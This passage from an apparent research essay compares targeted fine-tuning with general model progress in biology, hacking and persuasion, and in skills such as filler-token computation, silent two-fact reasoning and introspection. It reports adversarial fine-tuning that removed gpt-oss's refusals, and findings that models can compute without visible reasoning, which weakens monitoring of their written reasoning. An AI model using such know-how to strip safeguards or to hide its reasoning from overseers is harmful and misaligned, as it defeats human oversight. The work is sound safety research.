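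The tests also differ. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, while several of OpenAI's tests require a model to work out what went wrong in an experiment, which it can partly do through good general reasoning. Missing facts matter even less if the model can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A specially trained model with a web browser, like the one OpenAI trained, can similarly look up some of the facts it lacks.

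The OpenAI comparison is also a much weaker experiment, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed mainly in their data. An advantage elsewhere in gpt-oss's training could have hidden a loss from the missing data. Wallace and colleagues did not try pretraining gpt-oss further on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they list this as one way an attacker might do better than they did.

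But O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, were not trained as assistants and learned from far less text than a frontier model does. Nobody has shown that filtering works as well in a frontier model, which might infer a missing fact from related ones. The two findings are compatible if a forecaster applies them to different cases. A specialist built on a model trained on somewhat less biology is probably a usable guide to a stronger general model, but one built on a model with no training data on the subject could lead the forecaster to badly underestimate a general model that had such data.

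### Cybersecurity: general models pulled far ahead

OpenAI's simulated attacker had much less training material for hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges were rated high-school or college level, or were unrated. The researchers blocked web pages with the solutions and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

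Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five *cyber ranges*, imitation computer networks where an attack takes several linked steps. They rated four as easy and one as medium, and expected that a professional could complete all five. Without hints, o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored 0%.

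The two sources of improvement in biology were missing in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools, ignoring hints and abandoning promising approaches too early, which have little to do with security. The model already had extensive general training for this kind of work, and a few hundred hacking exercises added little.

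Other methods did no better. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and in a separate trial had the model choose the best of several possible next steps. Nothing they tried added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far repeated attempts would raise pass@k, here given as a percentage:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much repeated attempts help. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means they tend to fail for the same reasons. If *p* were 0.2, for example, solving 75% of the challenges would take 7 attempts with an α of 1 and 39 with an α of 0.5. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts, which would probably deter anyone attacking a live network.

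General models soon scored much higher. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 used 15 ranges, five of which had the same names and much the same descriptions as ranges in the gpt-oss study.

| General model | Ranges passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% |

Each of the last three models passed all five of the earlier ranges. GPT-5.5 also did so well on professional capture-the-flag challenges that the test could no longer measure improvement. The comparison is inexact because a model passed a range if it succeeded once in 16 trials, and OpenAI may have changed the ranges or challenges in the meantime. But gpt-oss had not completed any of the ranges unaided, so the lenient pass mark can't explain much of the difference.

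GPT-5.5 could not produce a working attack of the highest severity against well-protected software in its standard configuration. By September 2026, a later general model had gone further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, one above High. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

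Targeted training therefore lagged behind general progress from the start, and the gap widened quickly. The trained gpt-oss scored zero on the ranges, so a forecaster who had treated it as a preview of the next general models would have greatly underestimated them. Snell and colleagues had anticipated this problem with specially trained models whose scores stay at zero.

The reasons for the failures were more informative than the score. If a model fails mainly because it manages its time badly and gives up too soon, general training that fixes those faults should also improve its hacking, as in the earlier example of an attack with four mediocre components. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's higher pass rate on the ranges to persistence, which gpt-oss had lacked.

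It's less clear that the later skill arose naturally. The Codex models belong to OpenAI's line for programming, so their training may have included tasks close to hacking, such as repairing bugs. The same doubt applies to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking skill. The gpt-oss study shows only that a short course of hacking exercises, added to a model already trained to use a computer, was a poor substitute for whatever OpenAI did next.

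### Persuasion: small gains from training, large ones from general models

Political persuasion is easier to measure than hacking because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 adults in Britain in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each person talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group, in points on a 100-point agreement scale.

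They could then compare several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Fine-tuning open Llama models on successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open Llama models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of developers' own finished models | 0.63 |
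| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o, in place of the older one | 3.50 |

Scale had the clearest effect on persuasiveness among open models that the researchers had given identical chat training, where ten times the compute added 1.83 points. Among models whose developers had done their own final training, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. Outsiders believe GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are much larger than GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version.

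Hackenburg and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible replies, on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o had used an estimated 51 times as much pretraining compute, so the method had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 50.

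Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited resources could train and run highly persuasive models. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the small Llama model wrote the replies but a much larger reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, chose among them. Fine-tuning the small model on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the ordinary way to train in a skill, had no reliable effect. The extra persuasiveness therefore came mostly from the selection system rather than the Llama model. Someone with only a small model would first have to show that a small reward model also works.

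OpenAI's general training achieved more than this targeted method. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same scale, yet the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one. The researchers estimate that this is more than a model would gain from 100 times as much compute. By the time the small model matched the older GPT-4o, the newer version was already more persuasive. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two versions, so the gain may have been intended.

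### What persuasive training did to accuracy

More persuasive models tended to make more checkable claims. Across prompts, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The reward model also led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which suggests that the trained skill and the natural one work in a similar way. But at 0.3 points each, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the reward model's 2.32-point gain. Each claim may have a larger effect when there are few of them, or the reward model may also have picked replies that were better in some other way.

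When models made more claims, a smaller share of those claims was usually accurate. Using a reward model to choose replies lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy much more. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one, so general training had a larger side effect on accuracy here than persuasion training did.

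False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion almost unchanged. A model that has to produce many claims probably just gets more of them wrong.

### General models against expert persuaders

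The 2025 study did not show how any of these models compared with a skilled person. In June 2026, a group including several of the same researchers published that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which they later extended. They used general frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had no special training for the study, only an instruction to argue using information, which had worked best in 2025.

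Their opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All conversations were in writing, and the people receiving the arguments did not know whether a human was writing them.

| Human persuaders | Lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
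| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

Over the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion by about 13.9 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. About a year earlier, the Llama model with the reward model had moved opinion by about 9 points. The studies used different issues and control groups, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that a forecaster who used the trained Llama to predict how persuasive general models would be in 2026 would probably have guessed too low.

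Speed and volume explain most of the lead over humans. A debater's average reply was 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The frontier models could offer many more arguments in the same conversation, which the best prompt had also encouraged in 2025, but they were not necessarily better at choosing them.

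The newer models did not necessarily lose accuracy. On average, some were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. The people they talked to could hardly tell how accurate they were, since whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

The lead also held in another experiment that involved real money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect.

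Targeted training helped models catch up in persuasion, but general progress and a simple prompt increased persuasiveness more. It is not known whether the training would still add anything to a 2026 model. It added little to the finished models of 2025, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. Outsiders will find it hard to repeat the experiment on the newer conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts. One stated reason is that transcripts labeled with how much each person changed their mind could be used to train more persuasive models.

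## Skills trained into models first and seen in frontier models later

In biology, hacking and persuasion, general models already had some of the skill before anyone trained it further. Skills that general models seemed to lack when researchers first tried to train them in provide a stricter test of whether such training predicts what later models can do. At least three of these skills have since appeared in frontier models in some form: computing while processing meaningless text, combining two facts without writing out any steps, and reporting on internal states. Nobody gave the early trained models and the later frontier models the same tests, so these comparisons are less exact than the ones in persuasion.

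### Computing over meaningless tokens

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out its reasoning gives it more tokens to compute with and lets it record intermediate results. *Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, give the model the extra computation without letting it write anything down.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models to use filler tokens. In their main task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of numbers and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum:

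xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ ≡ 0 (mod 10), for some three different positions i, j and k

For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10, which counts as zero, and so do the second digits. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples, but one layer of attention can compare only pairs. Each dot can add up one of the 66 pairs, and the next layer can check whether adding any other number on the list brings a pair's sum to zero.

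A model with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10 million examples, got 100% of 12-number lists right with dots. Without dots, a model of the same design scored 66%, close to guessing on this task, even after five times as many training steps.

The model needed very specific training data to learn this. Half of its training examples used dots, and the other half contained the written-out sum of every pair, the calculation the dots had to replace. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, using lists of 14 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried written reasoning in which each step depended on the result of the last, as human reasoning usually does. The model then failed to use the dots in eight of nine training runs and made little use of them in the ninth.

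Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found that general models of that period (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) did not benefit from producing unrelated filler such as "a b c d e" before answering. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming the same of larger models. They expected the ability to use filler to emerge if ordinary text contained enough problems that a model can split into parallel parts, and enough examples of how to split them. They could not say when, because they had trained models of only one size, all from scratch, and so had no series of fine-tuned models from which to fit an emergence law.

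Frontier models showed this skill within about two years. In posts from December 2025 and early 2026, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, do better with filler, although nobody is known to have trained them to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his finding that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked facts.

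Brauer and colleagues then tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and told them to answer without written reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | 54%, 72% | Not tested |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Recall a name and pick out one of its letters | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
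| Solve a chain of simple equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

The largest gain came on the equations, which involve only whole-number arithmetic. Pfau and colleagues were right that the skill might emerge, but they had guessed that adding whole numbers would be too simple for large models to benefit from filler, and that guess was probably wrong. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model had nothing to compute yet.

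The skill is still not universal. Qwen 3, with 480 billion parameters, gained about 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition. The skill may also depend on how the model is prompted, since Brauer and colleagues put five solved examples with filler in every prompt. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained for reasoning, benefited from filler too, and could produce it itself when instructed not to reason in words. On the attempts where it did, its accuracy on the equations rose from about 29% to 46% with 25 counted numbers.

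### How alike the two kinds of filler use are

The trained-in skill raised accuracy on its own task from near chance to perfect. The natural skill gives smaller gains, but on several kinds of problem and with several kinds of filler. None of these studies shows that a general model can use dots to solve 3SUM.

Pfau and colleagues' trained model and DeepSeek V3, a general model, both held information about the answer in their activations at the dots. Pfau and colleagues froze most of their model, retrained its final attention layer to answer from fewer dots, and got 98% accuracy with 60% of them. Brauer and colleagues' evidence from DeepSeek V3 is stronger because they changed the activations. They copied what the model had stored at 100 dots while reading one question into a run on another question. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate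 answers, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases.

However, the two skills probably use the dots differently. The small model had to learn a special procedure that used one dot for each pair of numbers. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first recalled number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and their sum only in the last layers. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as without filler, but were spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues think this looks more like the model's ordinary computation, spread out, than like a hidden version of written reasoning. They base that on a visual comparison for one task and do not claim to have shown that the two are different procedures.

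If they are right, that would explain why the general models didn't need the special training. A model that can already do a calculation in one pass only has to use the extra positions to do it more reliably, whereas the small model had no existing ability that it could spread across them. DeepSeek V3 is also about 20,000 times larger than the small model. A forecaster who took the difficulty of training as a sign that general models would be slow to acquire the skill would have predicted it too late.

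Evidence on *pause tokens*, filler tokens that a developer adds to a model's vocabulary, supports the same conclusion. According to Brauer and colleagues, Goyal and others found gains on many benchmarks when models had pause tokens throughout pretraining, but mixed results when the tokens first appeared in fine-tuning. Introducing the tokens in fine-tuning was a poor proxy for pretraining with them, and it understated their benefit.

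### Combining two facts

Suppose a model knows that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, and that Guido van Rossum created Python. Someone asks it, "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?" and requires an immediate answer. The model has to do the following before it writes a single word:

1. An early layer must use "Kevin" and "favorite programming language" to retrieve Python.
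2. A later layer must take that internal result, which appears nowhere in the text, and use it to retrieve Python's creator.
3. The last layers must turn the result into the name Guido van Rossum.

The task is much easier for a model that is allowed to write out its steps. Once it has written "Python", it only has to recall one fact, who created Python. Researchers call answering without writing out the steps *two-hop latent reasoning*, and they call the middle item, Python, the *bridge entity*.

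Tests on real facts can be misleading because the model may have memorized the final answer. Asked for the spouse of the person who performed "Imagine", it could answer Yoko Ono without first identifying John Lennon, because many web pages mention her with the song. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues dropped questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing the facts.

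The researchers made up 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. To teach the models to combine facts as well as recall them, they included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", in the training data for 450 of the sets, both with written steps and with an immediate answer. They tested the models on the other 243 sets. Each question appeared in 30 different wordings so that the models would learn the facts rather than the wording.

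All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they scored at chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability of the right answer, which was about as high as that of an answer taken from a different question. This finer measure therefore showed no hidden progress, although such measures sometimes do for skills that appear to emerge suddenly.

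Balesni and colleagues then tried to remove two likely obstacles. The first was the order in which the model stores facts. If it stores the fact about Russ in a later layer than the fact about Hay, it retrieves Hay too late to use the fact about him. But random storage would put about half of the pairs in the right order, so this alone can't explain a score at chance. They forced the first kind of fact into the early layers and the second kind into later ones, but accuracy didn't change. They also gave the model extra training that pushed it to represent the bridge entity partway through the question. This didn't improve accuracy either. The model learned to represent the bridge entity for the training questions but not for new ones.

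### Why newly taught facts understate the skill

The result changed when one of the facts came from pretraining. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B an invented first fact, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and relied on what the model already knew about real languages, countries and other subjects for the second. The model got no practice at combining facts. Across 17 datasets, it recalled more than 99% of the taught facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required combining the two.

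If the model had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored about 64%, so it succeeded in roughly a third of those cases. That is far from reliable, but a shortcut can't explain it, because no document linked the fictional person to the answer. The same model had scored at chance after practising 450 questions that required combining facts, each in 30 wordings, so the source of the facts evidently mattered more than the practice.

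Balesni and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When a model trains on "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to output "Hay". When it trains on "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to "Hay" as input. The internal representation the model uses to produce a word may be useless for looking up facts about it, and nothing in the training connects the two. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because the model produces the word and then reads it as input.

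Pretraining puts much more pressure on a model to make that connection. Each invented bridge entity appeared in only two separate facts, however often the researchers reworded them. Python appears in an enormous number of sentences, as the answer, as the subject or in passing, so the model may form one representation of it that works as both answer and subject. The mixed experiment always put the real fact second, which also fits this explanation, because the second lookup has to accept an internal result instead of a word in the text. A test with the real fact first and the invented one second would be a useful check.

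This is still speculation. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by the mixed result and left the explanation to later work. They also point out that taught and natural facts are alike in at least one other way: models that learn "A is B" from either source often cannot answer the question in reverse. Models could also combine two invented facts from the same training document, but they may have done so by learning a direct link from Russ to Showing.

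### What later models can do

When Balesni and colleagues ran their tests, models already had some success combining real facts without written steps. The performance gap between answering with and without written steps seemed to shrink in larger models, though memorized answers may account for some of that. By early 2026, Greenblatt had reported that recent frontier models could combine two and even three real facts this way. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% on three-fact questions without any filler text.

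The letter task provides some evidence that general models go through the middle step. One question asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h". DeepSeek V3 got 61% of such questions right with no filler. Brauer and colleagues examined correct answers given with filler, and in 67% of cases the bridge entity, such as Chandigarh, was among the two strongest words they could read from the activations. Another language model, shown the 50 strongest words but not the question, had the bridge entity among its top two guesses in 93% of cases. The second step tests spelling rather than another fact about the city, so the task is a little different from asking who created Python. A model can also sometimes be right by guessing a common letter.

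Anyone who relied only on the experiments with invented facts would have greatly underestimated the general models. Balesni and colleagues themselves warned that their first result could suggest that models are fundamentally unable to combine facts silently, which would make reading a model's written reasoning look like a very dependable way to supervise it.

Fine-tuning had a smaller effect here than pretraining would, but a larger one in the privacy case. A researcher who trains new knowledge about a pathogen or a piece of software into a model should therefore expect the model to recite that knowledge better than it reasons with it.

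### Predicting one's own answers

The third case is a model's ability to report on itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not given. For example, they asked a model for the second letter of the reply it would give if told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would reply "Fuji" should say "u". The researchers suspect that a successful model silently works out its reply and then examines it, which would be another case of two-hop reasoning.

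Before fine-tuning, models answered questions about their own behavior poorly, scoring about the same as always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To check whether the models were only learning general patterns in the answers, the researchers also trained each model to predict a different one.

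| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o is more capable. More data didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%.

A model might still have an advantage in predicting itself simply because it resembles itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that differences in two models' data or in how they learn could produce the gap without introspection. Binder and colleagues' other main experiment partly answers this objection. They changed the trained GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without including any questions about itself.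 Where its behavior changed, it predicted the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

The trained skill was narrow. It failed when the model had to predict features of longer replies, such as the main character of a story it would write, and it did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user.

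### Reporting injected concepts

In October 2025 Anthropic published evidence that models could report something about their internal states without being trained to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model in the prompt that someone might inject a thought this way, and asked whether it noticed one.

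Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right layer and strength. They did so before the concept had affected their text, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. These were the most capable models Lindsey tested, and they generally did best. He stresses that the models still usually fail and that the mechanism may be shallow. He also did not directly demonstrate that the models represent their own state as a state, which he considers part of real introspective awareness.

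Binder and colleagues trained models to predict details of their own replies, such as the second letter, while Lindsey tested whether models notice a disturbance in their activations. These skills could depend on quite different computations. Even within Lindsey's experiments, one of the three introspective abilities he located was sensitive to a different layer from the other two. The two studies show that models can have some access to their own states, with or without special training, but they don't show that the skill Binder and colleagues trained later arose without such training. A better comparison would be to ask today's general models Binder and colleagues' original questions without first training them on the 30,000 examples.

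It is also unclear how natural the reports are. Macar, Yang and colleagues conclude in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that post-training largely brings them out, because detection is strongest when the model is acting as the trained assistant. Lindsey found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests. Neither kind of training appears to have aimed at introspection, so the skill still counts as natural in the sense used for forecasting. But a test of a pretrained model alone could have missed it.

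### Attempts to train, prompt and refute it

Work on open models shows how much a model's apparent skill at detecting injected concepts depends on elicitation. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although the logit lens showed signs of detection inside the model that faded in its last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

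*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a separate study that trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for the task and reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms. The models and tests may differ in detail, but a suitable prompt closes a good part of the gap between the default 0.3% and the trained model's 95.5% without any training. A forecaster who compared only those two rates would miss this and conclude that training had installed the skill.

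Researchers disagree about what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the effect in large open models, but found that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying what. They tend to guess common, concrete concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model's answers do carry some information about which of nine concepts was injected: 1.05 bits after prompting, up from 0.61. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time would take about 3.17 bits, so the model conveyed about a third of the information needed.

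Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but question whether this is introspection. A model might react to irregular activations and then mention it, as a person might sneeze without knowing anything about their nose. They are particularly wary of fine-tuned models, because training could install a mechanism specific to the task. Such a mechanism would be a separate skill, so the 95.5% may be weak evidence of what general training will produce.

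Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, come closest to a direct comparison, because they gave trained and untrained models the same test. They first showed that asking a small model whether it notices an injected concept is useless. Injecting a concept into Llama 8B made it more likely to say yes, but the increase was just as large when the question was whether the Moon is made of green cheese. They therefore injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked which one, since a general tendency to say yes can't help a model answer that.

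With five sentences, where guessing gives 20% accuracy, Llama models not yet trained on the task reached about 65% with 3 billion parameters and about 88% with 8 billion, at the best layer and strength. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained all three models on a version with ten sentences and averaged the results over many layers and strengths.

| Llama model | Untrained | Trained |
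|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 16.8% | 28.3% |

In this case, the same skill appears with scale and can also be trained into a model too small to have it naturally. But the trained small model's average is more than three times that of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and well above that of the trained 8-billion-parameter model. This would be unexpected if training had only given the small model slightly more of the general progress that larger models show, so it is not a faithful copy of a larger model. One possible reason for its high average is that an injection of fixed strength disturbs a small model more.

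The training data again affected how broadly the skill applied. The small model averaged only 28.2% when the researchers always injected concepts at the same layer during training, and 14.9% when they injected random noise instead of concepts. They also tested whether the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. One version of the training raised the small model's average on this task from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the researchers present it as successful transfer. The rise from about 50% to 100% at the most favorable layer and strengths is better evidence.

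### Skills that never appeared

All three cases are suspect as evidence because the skills are already known to have appeared later. Suppose researchers train 30 skills into models, and 10 of them appear in general models within three years. If someone writes up nine of those 10 but only two of the 20 that did not appear, a reader will see nine successes in 11 cases, a rate of 82%, when the true rate is 33%.

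There are ordinary reasons for such a gap. Researchers may post about a frontier model that suddenly benefits from meaningless dots, but they rarely report that a model lacks a skill. It is also hard to establish that a skill is absent, because the prompt may have been poor, as the 0.3% from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model illustrates. Even if the skill is absent, the next model may have it.

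Loose definitions add to the problem, because more later findings will seem to confirm an early skill if it is described broadly. The filler case counts as a success if the skill is defined as "gaining something from filler on some task", but there is no evidence here of success if it is defined as "solving 3SUM with dots". The problem is worse for self-knowledge, since the word "introspection" covers both Binder and colleagues' trained skill and Lindsey's untrained one.

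*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* comes closest to a counterexample. It reports that models failed to introspect about grammar and notes that the models in the earlier work needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. It therefore questions whether introspection can emerge in models that weren't trained to predict their own outputs. But it doesn't clearly show that a trained skill failed to appear later, because its questions about language differed from those used to train self-prediction, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Qwen 3's lack of improvement on addition is another partial counterexample, which results from DeepSeek and Kimi alone would not have shown.

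Selection can also work in the other direction. Researchers have little reason to train in a skill that general models are about to acquire anyway, so the skills they choose may be unusually slow to appear. Unlike many dangerous skills, these three mostly concern how well a model uses knowledge and computation it already has, which general training routinely improves. A laboratory technique that a developer has filtered out of the training data might never appear in later frontier models, even if it is easy to train in.

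A laboratory could measure the true rate at which skills it trains into models later appear in general models by fixing a list in advance. The list would include every skill it trains in, the exact test, the pass mark and the amount of prompting allowed. The laboratory would then run every test on each new general model and publish all the results, including scores of zero.

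## The dispute over where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Even with a list fixed in advance, a laboratory would have to decide whether a later model acquired a skill through general training or from training on similar tasks. Outsiders usually can't tell. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Beren Millidge, a researcher who works on training language models, suspects that Anthropic trained it on hacking directly. If he is right, one of the best-known examples of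 a naturally arising capability was largely trained in.

### The size of the jump

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

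A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Neither network has active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so these results apply to weakly defended targets.

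Anthropic's own tests show a sharper jump, especially in writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in software to do something its owner never allowed. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a university benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so on any of them under the standard test conditions.

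Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in writing exploits. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So the jump that needs explaining is mainly in exploit writing.

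### Two explanations

Carlini and colleagues argue that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic calls the skill "a direct result of that broader capability" on its page about the partner programme.

The phrase "did not explicitly train" is ambiguous. It could mean that training contained no security tasks, or that it contained some, such as repairing insecure code, but none that rewarded a successful attack. A news article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reports the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, but Carlini and colleagues don't claim this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) doesn't settle the matter. It says the model was trained on a mix of public, private and synthetic data and then underwent "substantial post-training", a term for all training after pretraining.

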